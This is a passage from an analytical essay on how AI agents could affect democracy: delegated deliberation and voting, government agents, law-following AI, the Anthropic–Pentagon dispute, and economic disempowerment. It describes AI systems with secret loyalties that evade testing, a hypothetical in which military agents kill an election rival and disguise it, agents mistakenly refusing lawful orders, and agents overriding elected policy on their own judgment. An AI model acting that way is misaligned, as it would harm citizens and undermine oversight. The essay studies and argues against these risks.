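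Cheap agents could thus narrow the gap between residents and developers, if residents have them. Sharp and colleagues discuss "universal basic agency", the idea that everyone is entitled, as a matter of justice, to an agent good enough to be useful. A government could run such an agent itself or subsidise private ones. Either would raise the minimum, but rich people could still buy something better.

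Sharp and colleagues warn that a single public agent could lock people into one provider and weaken competition. The agent would also have a conflict of interest. A resident who opposes the council's road charge, for example, would have to confide in the council's own software. Legal aid is a better model because the state pays the lawyers but does not direct them. Hidalgo's open marketplace, where people control their own data, would make it easier to switch agents.

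For a single consultation, it would be simpler for the council to require every agent to run on the same model under the same limits, with an independent body in charge. Nobody could then buy a better negotiator, though some people would still give better instructions. The council would also have to let residents take part without an agent because some people, as Sharp and colleagues point out, will refuse to use one on principle.

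### What Lazar and Cuéllar would not delegate

Lazar and Cuéllar think something would be missing even if everyone had an equally good and faithful agent. They apply this argument to each of the three problems Warren says a democracy must solve.

The first is **including people**. A resident who has always felt ignored has reason to speak for herself, and her neighbours have reason to hear from her directly. An agent can pass on her opinion, but it can't give her and her neighbours the experience of dealing with each other. Lazar and Cuéllar think that if a council relies on agents to represent a minority that never comes to meetings, it gets only a poor substitute for inclusion.

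The argument about will-formation is that discussion changes what people want. A driver who arrives thinking only about the cost of the charge may leave also thinking about a neighbour's asthma. Software that finds the best compromise between people's existing views skips this change. Lazar and Cuéllar welcome AI that helps people find common ground, but they say the process cannot be fully outsourced.

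They are strictest about binding decisions. Residents who lose the vote on the road charge have good reason to accept the result only if they can see how it was reached and challenge mistakes, which requires a simple procedure. Anyone can understand a count of ballots, but publishing the billions of numbers inside a language model would not show a citizen how it reached a decision. In their view, an election is a fair way to settle conflicting claims, and "computational democracy" wrongly treats it as a problem of finding out what voters want.

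The experiments give some support to the point about will-formation. In the study by Anthis and colleagues, people's own preferred budgets changed by 15.4 percentage points on average when they took part themselves and by 13.9 when an agent took part for them. The difference is real but small, which suggests that being represented doesn't stop people from reconsidering, perhaps because the interview makes them think. Some of the change in both cases is probably noise, because few people give exactly the same percentages twice. Habermolt users are often unaware of the discussion, so there is less reason to expect them to change their minds.

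Agents may also agree too quickly. *AI and Collective Decisions* (2026) warns that premature consensus can silence disagreement and weaken legitimacy. In its design, AI shows participants one another's experiences without merging them into a single opinion, and the losers' willingness to accept the result is a goal in its own right.

### What absent citizens would have instead

One reply is that citizens already delegate nearly everything. They elect representatives, join parties and hire lawyers, and rarely know what these people say on their behalf. Lazar and Cuéllar accept this and see no decisive reason to rule out delegating some tasks to agents too. Hidalgo points out that if every digital twin copied the vote of its user's member of parliament, the results would be the same as today's. An agent could improve on this only by voting differently from the member when its user disagrees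 with the member's vote.

But a member of parliament speaks and votes in public. Journalists and opponents study her record, and voters can remove her even if most of them never read a bill. Only one person supervises a private agent, and judging by the record on Habermolt, that person may rarely intervene. A politician can also explain herself to the people who lost, and she can bear the consequences of a bad decision. Delegating to an agent therefore lacks some of the safeguards that make it reasonable to delegate to a politician.

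The other reply is that many people will have no voice without an agent. Someone who works nights will not go to the meeting about the road charge, so she will neither feel included there nor have her mind changed. It is unfair to compare her agent with an ideal citizen who attends every meeting. This seems to me a good answer where agents only supply information. If her agent reports that there are no buses when her shift ends, the council learns something it would otherwise have missed.

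The answer fails if agents replace people who would have come. Suppose 100 residents normally attend a council meeting. If 900 absent residents send agents and all 100 still come, the agents have added to the meeting. But if 60 of the 100 stay at home because their agents can go, the people in the room have fewer neighbours to listen to and learn from. The council may also feel less pressure to hold meetings at better times or provide childcare. A trial should therefore measure in-person attendance before and after agents are allowed, as well as how many agents take part.

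### An agent that casts a vote

An agent that votes in a referendum is the hardest case, first because it may not know what its user wants. A resident might have told it that she cares about clean air and worries about money, which does not settle how she would vote on a £5 charge. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that leading models systematically fail to recognise when stated preferences leave a choice open. An agent may therefore make the choice itself and present it as hers. She could correct this later in a discussion, but not once her vote has been counted.

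Mistakes by agents are also more dangerous than mistakes by voters, because many agents may run on the same model and make the same mistake. Say 200,000 residents vote on the road charge themselves and support it by 104,000 to 96,000. Agents vote for another 120,000 who would have stayed at home and who are evenly divided. The agents vote as 95% of these residents would want, but the model misclassifies complaints about petrol prices as opposition to the charge, so all 6,000 errors turn supporters into opponents. The agents' votes split 54,000 to 66,000, and the charge loses by 162,000 to 158,000. If the errors had been equally common on both sides, they would have cancelled out.

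The secret ballot would make such an error hard to find, because officials could not compare a vote with the voter's wishes without learning how she voted. Secret voting also protects people partly because they have no proof of how they voted. Storing a voter's instructions in an agent's memory could weaken that protection, since an employer or a vote-buyer could demand to see them.

Voting agents could make up for low turnout. *Generative AI voting* (2024) tested this by simulating more than 50,000 AI voters in 363 real elections. Giving AI representatives to people who were likely to abstain produced fairer results, especially with proportional methods such as equal shares, which gives each voter an equal part of a budget to spend on projects she supports. AI representatives may suit votes on a city's small projects, where a mistake about what one group wants misdirects some of the money,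 but in a referendum with two options a similar mistake can reverse the result. The voters were simulated, so nobody could ask them whether they wanted an agent to vote for them.

The argument that citizens would otherwise have no voice is also weak for voting. Someone who misses a meeting may have had no realistic way to attend, but voting takes little time, and postal ballots or longer polling hours can help people who find it difficult. Others abstain on purpose, because they dislike both options or would rather leave the choice to people who know more, and an agent that votes for them overrides that decision.

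An agent can still do most of the preparation for a vote and leave its user to mark the ballot herself. It could explain the question, point out that the charge would cost her £1,200 a year, predict how she would vote and explain why, and remind her when the polls close. A city that wanted to know what non-voters thought could publish their agents' predictions beside the official result, without giving the predictions legal force, much as Hidalgo proposed. If the two differed widely, the council could interview a random sample of non-voters before deciding whether the predictions were right.

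## Agents that carry out the orders of government

Agents that carry out government orders may make decisions about residents, whereas an agent that helps a resident prepare for a vote leaves the decision to her. If a city adopts a road charge, for example, somebody has to send the bills, hear appeals and decide who is exempt. Agents could do much of this work faster than the council's staff, but they would also replace people who can refuse an order.

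### The people a ruler depends on

No mayor or president can do much alone. Suppose the mayor wants to punish the loudest opponents of the road charge. She asks for the camera records of everyone who drove to a protest, so that inspectors can visit their businesses. A database manager has to run the search, a lawyer has to approve it and the inspectors have to make the visits. The manager may refuse, the lawyer may ask for the order in writing and take three weeks to reply, and an inspector may call a journalist. Because the mayor knows they might resist, she may never give the order.

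If 50 people must carry out an order and each has a 5% chance of refusing or exposing it, there is only an 8% chance that none of them will (0.95^50). Replacing 40 of them with agents that always comply raises that chance to 60% (0.95^10).

Officials do not decide independently whether to obey an order. They copy their colleagues and fear for their jobs, and a ruler can replace those who refuse with more loyal people. Many bureaucracies have carried out terrible orders. Officials' ability to refuse is therefore an unreliable check on rulers, but removing it could still matter a great deal, because a few refusals are sometimes enough to stop an order.

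### How the check could disappear

The change would probably begin for good reasons. The council gives agents the routine work and does not replace the staff who leave. The remaining staff supervise thousands of decisions a day but see only summaries. Later, to speed things up, the mayor gets direct access to the system, so she can type the order about the protesters herself. The agent searches the records, matches number plates to businesses and books the inspections, and no official learns of the order in time to object.

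Lazar and Cuéllar warn that leaders could wear the administration or the army "like an exoskeleton" that moves as they do. Developers build agents to carry out instructions, and by default agents do not refuse on grounds of conscience.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) applies similar reasoning to outright seizures of power. Coups have always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and advanced AI could make many of these people unnecessary. One danger is AI that is openly loyal to a head of government. Another is a secret loyalty built into a system, which later tests may miss. A third is that a small group could have exclusive access to AI far better than anyone else's, for instance for planning or cyberattacks. A secret loyalty is especially hard to guard against because even an honest government would not know whom its agents served.

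This argument is about what future systems might do. It is most convincing for work that people do at a computer. An agent can freeze a bank account, but a ruler would still need police and soldiers to clear a square full of protesters, unless autonomous weapons replaced them too. A state that needs less of its citizens' labour may also have less to fear from a strike.

### Surveillance that leads to action

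Surveillance used to be limited by the number of people who could study what the state collected. If an official needs half an hour to review one resident's journeys and public posts, checking all 500,000 people in a city would take about 150 officials a year. Most governments would therefore look closely at only a few people.

Older AI tools partly removed this limit by transcribing calls or recognising faces. Lazar and Cuéllar point out that newer models can take in text, sound and video together and draw conclusions from them. An agent can then act on those conclusions, for example by opening a tax inquiry or cancelling a permit. They call such a system "the perfect software Stasi", after East Germany's secret police.

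Errors also become more dangerous when one system both finds suspects and penalizes them. If an agent wrongly suspected 1% of the city's 500,000 residents, it would target 5,000 innocent people. Officials who have to approve each penalty may notice that a file makes no sense, but if the agent sends penalties itself, nobody checks the file before the penalty reaches the accused.

### Emergencies

Even obedient agents may need legal authority to do what a leader wants, and an emergency can provide it. Governments often gain exceptional powers during a war or a disaster, and some keep them afterwards. Lazar and Cuéllar suggest three ways agents could help create such an emergency. Terrorists might use them to develop weapons. A state might lose control of agents it built as weapons. A race between states to build better agents might become the reason to restrict political and economic freedom.

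Emergency powers and AI agents are more dangerous together than separately. Governments have struggled to use emergency powers fully when officials were too few or too reluctant, and agents could carry out orders in large numbers without objecting. But software permissions can also expire automatically. A parliament could give agents access to phone records for 30 days and require a new vote to extend it. This safeguard would work only if the executive did not control the system that enforced the deadline.

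### Faster services and fewer favours

Officials who are free to refuse unlawful orders can also obstruct lawful ones. A clerk can delay a permit until the applicant pays a bribe. Staff who dislike the road charge can lose the paperwork for it, even though voters elected the council that adopted it. Lazar and Cuéllar accept that a more effective bureaucracy could strengthen self-government, because citizens' decisions would be carried out.

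Poorer residents might gain the most from public agents. Forms take up more of the time and energy of people who already have little, and Sharp and colleagues suggest that these agents could fill in the forms and look for unclaimed benefits. A night-shift nurse could receive her exemption from the road charge without knowing it existed. Sharp and colleagues also warn that if governments design services around agents, people without one may find it harder to get help.

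Agents could also look for favouritism. Human auditors usually have time to read only a sample of public tenders, but agents could read every one and flag a company that keeps winning as the only bidder, or an official who approves contracts for a relative's firm.

Many of the benefits of these agents depend on the same data as the abuses. To find a nurse who qualifies for an exemption, an agent must connect her job, working hours and journeys. Those records would also help a mayor find protesters. A council can reduce the danger by letting the agent check only whether someone qualifies, without showing it where she drove.

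### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, named an AI system called Diella "minister of state for artificial intelligence" and gave it a role in public procurement, where corruption is a persistent problem. Diella had begun as a chatbot that helped citizens use the government's online portal. It has no ministry, staff or budget of its own, according to ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción* (2026).

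A year later, Diella seemed to be doing little of this work. The head of Albania's procurement agency told the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network that the project was still in development and that its technical specifications were barely finished. Ilir Kristaqi, a digital expert in Tirana, called it a standard electronic service with a human face and a name.

Meanwhile, prosecutors were investigating the state agency that built and runs Diella. They allege that agency officials rigged tenders worth tens of millions of euros for a criminal group, and they have charged the agency's director. ABC Color reports no sign that anyone used Diella to rig the tenders. The case still exposes the weak point in the plan, because an incorruptible program does not help much if the people who control it take bribes.

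It is also unclear who would answer for Diella's mistakes. The government never named a person who was legally responsible for Diella's decisions. A losing bidder can sue a minister or vote against her, but these remedies are little use against a chatbot. The opposition has taken the question of responsibility to the Constitutional Court.

In November 2026, Diella presented a new system of centralised procurement in a video message (24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*, 2026). AI would analyse risks and prepare documents, and Diella would keep a file on each business so that firms no longer had to collect papers for every bid (Albeu's *Rama on the new procurement model*). Rama also announced a second system, Gjoni, and promised that anyone with doubts would be able to check the process by hand (Albeu's *After "Diella," "Gjoni" is created*). That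 promise matters more than Diella's ministerial title, and outsiders can test it once the first contracts go through.

In the United States, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention already uses AI to sort public comments, and the armed forces have used Anthropic's Claude on classified networks. These examples show that officials are giving AI access to sensitive work before deciding what it should refuse to do, though they do not show that agents can run a government office unaided.

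### Which orders an agent should refuse

In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose that governments use only agents that refuse to break the law, even when their principals tell them to. They contrast these agents with "AI henchmen", which obey the law only when it serves their principal. A drug smuggler obeys the speed limit for a similar reason: he wants to avoid being stopped by the police, and would speed if he were sure of getting away with it.

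An AI henchman could be more dangerous than a human one. It has no wish to save itself, so prosecutors cannot persuade it to testify by offering a shorter sentence, and its owner may be able to erase its memory. In one of the article's hypothetical cases, a president who is losing an election secretly orders a team of military AI agents to kill her rival. The agents hack his self-driving campaign bus, steer it off a bridge, and make the attack look like the work of foreign hackers.

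Punishing an agent's principal afterwards is often enough to deter ordinary crime, but O'Keefe and colleagues note that legal immunity protects many officials. They therefore want anyone who deploys an agent in government to show beforehand that it follows the law. The agent would have legal duties but no rights of its own. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, calls this legal status the proposal's central innovation and finds a parallel in Spanish law.

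The proposal does not require perfect obedience to every rule. Its authors care most about the core of constitutional and criminal law and the basic duty not to injure others, and they are unsure which other laws to include. For the council, it might work like this:

| Order | Response |
|---|---|
| Bill every driver who owes the charge | Comply |
| End the exemption for night workers after a lawful vote | Comply, even if the result seems harsh |
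| Give camera records to another agency when the law is unclear | Consult a lawyer and wait |
| Find protesters so that inspectors can harass them | Refuse |
| Delete records that a court has demanded | Refuse |

### Who interprets the law

The hardest cases are orders that may or may not be lawful. O'Keefe and colleagues would let an agent take some legal risk, since an agent that stopped at every doubt would be useless. I think the acceptable risk should depend on whether someone can undo the harm. If there is a 20% chance that a parking fine is unlawful, the agent can send it and let the driver appeal, but it should not carry out a deportation that has the same chance of being unlawful.

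Agents will also refuse lawful orders by mistake. If a government gives its agents a million orders a year, 100 of them illegal, and the agents refuse 95% of the illegal orders and 1% of the lawful ones, they will block 95 illegal orders and about 10,000 lawful ones. Officials would soon demand a way to override these refusals. If a mayor controls the override, the agents no longer protect against her illegal orders. Giving control to her own lawyers is not much safer, because she can dismiss them. A quick ruling from a judge or an independent inspector would be safer, though slower than either.

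Human officials can refuse an improper order and also tell others about it. An agent that only refuses to search for the protesters does not tell anyone that the mayor asked. Letting agents leak documents whenever they suspect wrongdoing would be risky, since they could be mistaken or tricked. It would be better to automatically send every refused order to an auditor outside the executive, who could decide whether to act.

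Testing an agent before deployment has limits, because the agent may behave differently once it is in use, and a government that controls the model could retrain it after approval. Approval should therefore cover only one version, and the auditor should be able to check that this is the version in use.

### When the government changes the law

Many modern autocrats have done little that was plainly illegal at the time. They won elections, then used their majorities to weaken courts, the press and other rivals. Scholars call this autocratic legalism. If a legislature passes a law that lets a mayor deny permits to "disruptive" groups, an AI agent that follows the law will deny those permits.

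Developers could design an agent to put constitutional law above ordinary statutes, so that it refused orders given under an unconstitutional law. This would help as long as independent courts interpreted the constitution. If the government had packed the courts, the agent would have to follow their rulings or decide for itself that the rulings were no longer valid. Tying agents to an earlier version of the law would be worse, because a democracy must be able to repeal its own laws.

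Law-following AI is therefore a much better defence against a sudden coup than against slow legal change. It would probably have stopped the agents that attacked the campaign bus. People would still have to defend elections and courts themselves against a patient government with a large majority. Delaying dangerous changes would be a modest improvement. Agents could apply a new parking rule immediately, but apply a law that postponed an election only after several independent bodies had confirmed it. Those bodies would need protection from the government.

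### Anthropic and the Department of Defense

A dispute in the United States has tested whether a company may limit how a government uses its AI. In July 2025, Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Department of Defense that prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons.

In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put the phrase "any lawful use" into its AI contracts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Claude (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sues US Government Over Supply Chain Risk Label*). Hegseth then formally declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and his department ordered the company's products removed within 180 days.

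Two courts reached different results because they were applying different laws. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains the distinction:

- **California, 27 August.** The law defines a supply-chain risk as possible sabotage or subversion by "an adversary". Judge Rita Lin ruled that enforcing contract terms in good faith did not fit this definition, and set the designation aside. She also found that the department had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it, Fortune (2026) reports.
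- **Washington, D.C., 25 September.** The other law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product. Two of three judges held that training Claude not to perform certain tasks was manipulation in this sense, whatever the motive.

The majority had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's good intentions, but held that the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026)). Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She did not think the law treated "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk (Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

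The Washington ruling lets the department keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work, but it does not ban Anthropic from the whole federal government. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the administration urged the court on 18 November to refuse. Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the court would probably agree to a rehearing. The evidence for this prediction is thin, as it consists of three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed rulings in favour of the executive.

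### Obedient agents and unelected vetoes

TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'* reports that the department argued private companies should not dictate how the armed forces operate. This is a serious democratic objection because voters can remove a president but not a chief executive. A company can also change its model with a single update, and the limits it sets may be sensible now but self-serving under a later owner.

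Anthropic answered that it did not want to make operational decisions. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that these decisions belong to the military and described the two exceptions as limits on broad areas of use. He also argued that current AI was too unreliable for autonomous weapons.

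A limit that a company states openly is more like a refusal to sell than a veto, because the government can buy from someone else. Even Judge Lin's ruling left the department free to do so (Outlook Business' *A US judge has blocked the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic*). For the same reason, one company's refusal protects citizens only if its rivals refuse too. The objection becomes much stronger when there is only one capable supplier, or when the limits are hidden and officials discover them during an operation.

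Agents that judged orders by their own morality would be a greater problem. Suppose a newly elected council cuts a benefit, and its agents keep paying it because they judge the cut cruel. When a few human officials object to a policy, the others usually carry it out, but thousands of agents running on one model would all refuse together, and voters would have no way to overrule them. The law is a better basis for refusal because legislators can change it in public, and developers already write rules that tell their models to obey it.

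The Washington ruling shows that even this basis may be fragile. It concerned uses that the department considered lawful, so it does not settle whether a company may train a model to refuse illegal orders. But governments rarely admit that an order is illegal. If a department believes its order is lawful and the agent refuses, the department could again complain that the supplier has manipulated the product. Legislators could prevent this by requiring the government's AI agents to refuse specified illegal orders and by stating that such training is not a supply-chain risk.

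They would also have to decide what "lawful" permits. Many surveillance laws were written when studying everyone's records would have taken a huge number of clerks, so legislators had little reason to forbid it. An agent could follow those laws exactly and still watch a whole city. If Congress banned mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, "any lawful use" would exclude both, and the public would not have to depend on a company's contract to prevent them.

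For the most coercive decisions, a government can also keep people in the chain of command. If each person has a 5% chance of refusing, as in the earlier example, 14 people are enough to make it more likely than not that at least one will refuse or expose an order. They would need to see the order itself, have time to read it and be hard to dismiss. A council could let agents send every road-charge bill but require several officials to approve any search for a named driver's journeys.

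## Economic dependence and the companies that own the agents

Agents reduce the number of officials a government needs, and they may reduce the need for workers of every kind across the economy. Lazar and Cuéllar argue that this could harm democracy even if no agent ever wrote to a voter or a council. In their account, agents displace workers, most of the gains go to a few technology companies, and inequality grows. Voters who expect nothing from the status quo then turn to leaders who promise simple solutions and attack the courts, the press and other checks on their power.

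### From lost jobs to democratic decline

Sharp and colleagues cite studies of the whole economy that found relatively stable employment, but also studies of the most exposed industries, where firms hired fewer junior staff while senior employment held steady or grew. Both findings can be true, because a firm can stop recruiting graduates without dismissing anyone. Most of the research they cite predates agents that can run a whole workflow, so it may be a poor guide to how such agents will affect jobs.

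If agents replace workers, some of the money now paid in wages could go to the companies that own the agents. American employers pay more than $12.5 trillion a year in wages and salaries, Lazar and Cuéllar note, while Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and Meta together had about $2.06 trillion in revenue in 2024. If those five companies captured a tenth of the wage bill, their revenue would rise by about 60%. They would capture much less if competition pushed the price of an agent far below the wage it replaced. The gain would then go to employers and their customers, which might still increase inequality, since most people own few shares.

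Rau and Stokes (2024), in *Income inequality and the erosion of democracy in the twenty-first century*, examined what happens to unequal democracies. They looked for countries between 1995 and 2020 where elected leaders weakened both the voters' hold on government and the checks from courts and legislatures, and found 23 such periods in 22 countries. Their simplest model estimates the probability p that a democracy is eroding in a given year:

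ln(p / (1 − p)) = −4.934 + 0.067 × Gini

The Gini coefficient measures income inequality on a scale from 0 (everyone earns the same) to 100. The predicted risk of democratic erosion is 4% for a country as equal as Sweden, 8.4% for one as unequal as the United States and 31% for South Africa. Each extra point raises the odds of erosion by about 7%. If agents raised the American Gini coefficient by five points, a very large change, the predicted risk would rise from 8.4% to about 11%.

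That calculation treats a correlation as a cause. Rau and Stokes think reverse causation is unlikely, and they found the same association in more than 100 statistical models. But all of those models use the same roughly two dozen episodes, so they are weaker evidence than that many independent tests would be. Ansell and Samuels (2018) found no clear evidence across countries that inequality harms the quality of democracy. They point out that inequality fell in Brazil in the 2000s without any improvement in its democracy, and that Turkey's democracy declined with no apparent change in inequality.

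Comparisons of one country over time are closer to the AI scenario, in which inequality grows while a country's history and culture stay much the same. Douwenga, van Ham and colleagues (2026), in *Enough is enough?*, found fairly robust evidence that support for democracy is lower in a country when its inequality is higher. They could not rule out that the difference between countries was spurious. Lower support for democracy also does not amount to an attack on the courts.

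Researchers also disagree about how inequality would do this damage. Stokes argues that it polarises voters, who then tolerate attacks on institutions by their own side (UChicago News' *New book highlights economic inequality at the heart of democratic backsliding*). Rau and Stokes (2025), in *Reply to Fiscella*, concede that polarisation does not explain the whole connection. The rich might also do the damage directly, without a change in how voters behave. *Does inequality undermine democracy?*, which judges the evidence weak, describes a theory that as the gap grows, a wealthy elite has more reason to fear the majority and more money to spend on resisting it.

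The best precedent for the whole sequence is the loss of American factory jobs after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. Lazar and Cuéllar write that unemployment took more than a decade to recover and that the new jobs generally paid less. *Importing Political Polarization?* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2020) found that the areas most exposed to Chinese imports became more likely to send a Republican to Congress. Exposed majority-white counties moved towards conservative Republicans, while exposed majority-minority counties moved towards liberal Democrats. Lost jobs can therefore change how people vote, in a direction that depends on who the voters are, but electing another party is not in itself democratic decline.

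Agents may also harm different people than factory closures did. The closures ruined whole towns, whose voters shared a grievance and, in the Midwest, had unusual weight in presidential elections. Young graduates who can't find office work are scattered across large cities. They may be just as angry, but they won't necessarily vote like former steelworkers.

### A state that does not need its people

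Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that governments serve their citizens partly because they depend on them. Voting is the visible check on government, but citizens also have influence because the state needs them to work, pay taxes and staff its offices and armies. States built schools because they needed skilled workers, and extended political rights partly because they needed willing soldiers.

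Governments would depend less on workers for tax revenue if agents did most of the work. Workers have received about 60% of American national income for more than a century, so a flat tax on all income would draw about 60% of its revenue from them. If agents did so much of the work that wages fell to 10% of income, the same tax would raise as much from the same national income, but only 10% of the revenue would come from workers. A general strike would then threaten a tenth of the government's revenue instead of most of it, and educating the next generation would add little to that revenue.

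Kulveit and colleagues compare this future with rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue instead of taxing their people. Such governments can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite, and their citizens take less part in politics. In the milder version of the argument, people in an AI-powered state might be rich, safe and well served, and still vote, but have little influence over what the government did. In the extreme version, people could not secure even food and land, because AI systems would outbid them.

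Competition can drive this process even if nobody plans it and no AI system goes rogue. Companies that keep people in charge of decisions lose business to those that don't, and states that keep people in charge fall behind their rivals. The changes also reinforce each other, because companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the money on politics, and the policies they win make further replacement easier.

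Oil states are an imperfect comparison. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and remains one, which suggests that strong institutions can survive oil wealth, although Norwegians still work and pay taxes. Pensioners do little paid work, yet politicians court them because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners live in a state that still depends on everyone else's work and taxes. If it depended on nobody's, elections would be almost the only check left, and a government that wanted to weaken them would have less to lose.

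Citizens could also keep their influence by owning part of the machines, for example through a public fund that paid everyone a dividend. Such a fund would more reliably provide income than political power. Workers can withhold their labour from a government they oppose, but people who live on a state dividend have no labour to withhold, and the government can threaten to cut their payments.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe a society sliding towards disaster without serious opposition, with feedback loops that only make things worse. He argues that, historically, people have interpreted new technologies, organised against them and changed their course, sometimes before they arrived. Kulveit and colleagues had expected the objection that people would notice and resist. They answer that the economy, culture and the state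 would all be moving the same way, so citizens could not easily use one to correct the others. Jedlička still thinks conflict over the expected arrival of advanced AI may itself be the greatest disruption.

### AI money in the 2026 American elections

The midterm elections of November 2026 were an early test of whether a wealthy AI industry could overcome public opposition. Two networks of super PACs, groups that may spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates, fought over regulation. Leading the Future wants light rules and a single national law that overrides state laws. Its donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards.

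AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to a tracker run by the writer Molly White and cited in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives higher totals, with at least $54 million for Leading the Future and more than $63 million for Public First. The Public First figure is the group's own. The higher totals may also cover state races and other costs.

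Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculates from federal records that the networks spent $21.3 million on a single candidate, Alex Bores, who had co-written New York's law on advanced AI and was running in a Democratic primary for Congress. Leading the Future opposed him, Public First supported him, and he lost. But the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. The victory also cost Leading the Future a planned second donation of $25 million, which Brockman dropped after OpenAI's employees protested.

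Of the 48 candidates Leading the Future backed, 41 won, compared with 10 of Public First's 17. The gap is weak evidence of influence because Leading the Future put much of its money into safe seats. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows how safe races raised the win rate of the cryptocurrency industry's main network, which won all 74 races where its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future took a risk in the general election by spending $4.8 million on a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, and she lost. Candidates who win may still take positions their donors oppose. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, and he then came out in favour of state AI regulation.

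Elon Musk, whose companies include the maker of Grok, donated $486 million, far more than both networks together. He gave mostly for reasons that had little to do with AI rules, and only two of the 40 candidates he supported with at least $100,000 won (Hindustan Times' *Elon Musk gave super PACs $486 million to back Republican candidates* (2026)).

These results support Jedlička. Two-thirds of voters said in an exit poll that AI would do society more harm than good, and voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. But people in 2026 still had jobs, wages and taxes to withhold, so we cannot tell from the election how much resistance would achieve once they no longer had these.

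The money can still buy influence when the donors' candidates lose. A bill in Congress must pass both chambers and avoid a veto, so a donor who wants no new law needs only enough allies to block one. A candidate who remembers what happened to Bores may decide not to write a bill at all. Some money also goes to people already in power. Citation Needed, White's publication, counts $42 million in contributions from AI industry sources to Donald Trump during the 2026 cycle.

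### What the owner of an agent controls

Companies could gain more power from the agents they own than from donations. Suppose a resident lets one company's agent read her mail, compare prices, pay her bills, book her travel and deal with the council. Lazar and Cuéllar call such an agent a universal intermediary. Its owner can shape almost everything she does with a computer, while a social media company can shape what she sees on its site.

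The company can use some of this power to influence what reaches her. If she asks for the cheapest way to commute once the road charge begins, the agent may rank a ride-hailing firm that pays the agent's maker above a bus that costs half as much, and she would have to do the search herself to find out. The company also controls what she can do. It may decide that its agents will not help organise a boycott or will not appeal more than one fine a week, and she cannot vote on the rule or easily find out why it exists. Her agent would also have information about her debts, illnesses and political friends, which older software inferred from the behaviour of millions of similar people.

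A company that owns AI agents cannot tax or imprison its users, and it is subject to the law. But laws usually forbid only the worst conduct, so the company settles the rest through its design choices. Sharp and colleagues add that people with few alternatives are likely to depend on agents most. If their accounts are suspended, a wealthy resident can call her accountant, but a disabled resident who relies on the agent for every form may miss a benefit payment.

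Other firms also have power over an agent, because whoever runs a system decides which agents may connect to it. An agent that cannot connect to a bank, a shop or the council's website can only give advice. A large platform could admit its own agent and block its rivals' agents.

### Changing agents and using open models

If the resident could switch to a better agent in an afternoon, her current provider would have good reason to treat her well. How easily she can switch depends largely on whether she can take the agent's memory with her. Suppose a rival would save her £5 a month, but she would need 20 hours to teach it her accounts, preferences and unfinished business. If she values her time at £15 an hour, switching costs her £300, which would take five years to recover. If she could transfer the memory in an hour, she would recover the cost in three months. The longer she uses an agent,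 the more she would have to teach a new one, so companies could offer cheap agents at first and exploit their users later.

The cost of running a model of a given quality has been falling, which helps new firms enter the market. But better models tend to cost more per unit of text, and harder tasks use more text. If the unit price halves while a task needs four times as much text, the task costs twice as much. Sharp and colleagues expect most people to have access to basic agents, but access to the most valuable uses to remain unequal. A basic agent may be good enough for filling in forms, in which case the company that makes the best agent has little power over people who use it for that task.

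Open models offer a different protection, because the developer cannot secretly change or withdraw a copy that someone has already downloaded. A cooperative or a public library could run such a model as an agent for its members, even if it were somewhat worse than the best commercial one. It would still have to pay for computers and skilled staff, and large companies have the advantage there. These companies also use data from their users to improve their agents, which attracts more users. Open models also do not solve the problem of banks that accept only approved agents.

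Lazar and Cuéllar think a competitive market in agents would greatly reduce the danger, but they doubt that one would last without deliberate support, because so few companies came to control earlier digital platforms. The two most helpful rules would give users the right to take their agent's memory with them in a form that rivals can read, and require banks, large platforms and public offices to accept any agent that meets the same security standard. Both rules carry a risk, since a memory that is easy to export is also easier to steal.

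Competition among agent makers would not protect jobs. Kulveit and colleagues think it would speed up job losses, because it rewards the firms that replace workers fastest. If twenty rival companies sold cheap agents, a resident would have a real choice of agent, but she could still end up without work, and her government could have little need of her taxes.

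## Proving who is human and disclosing who is not

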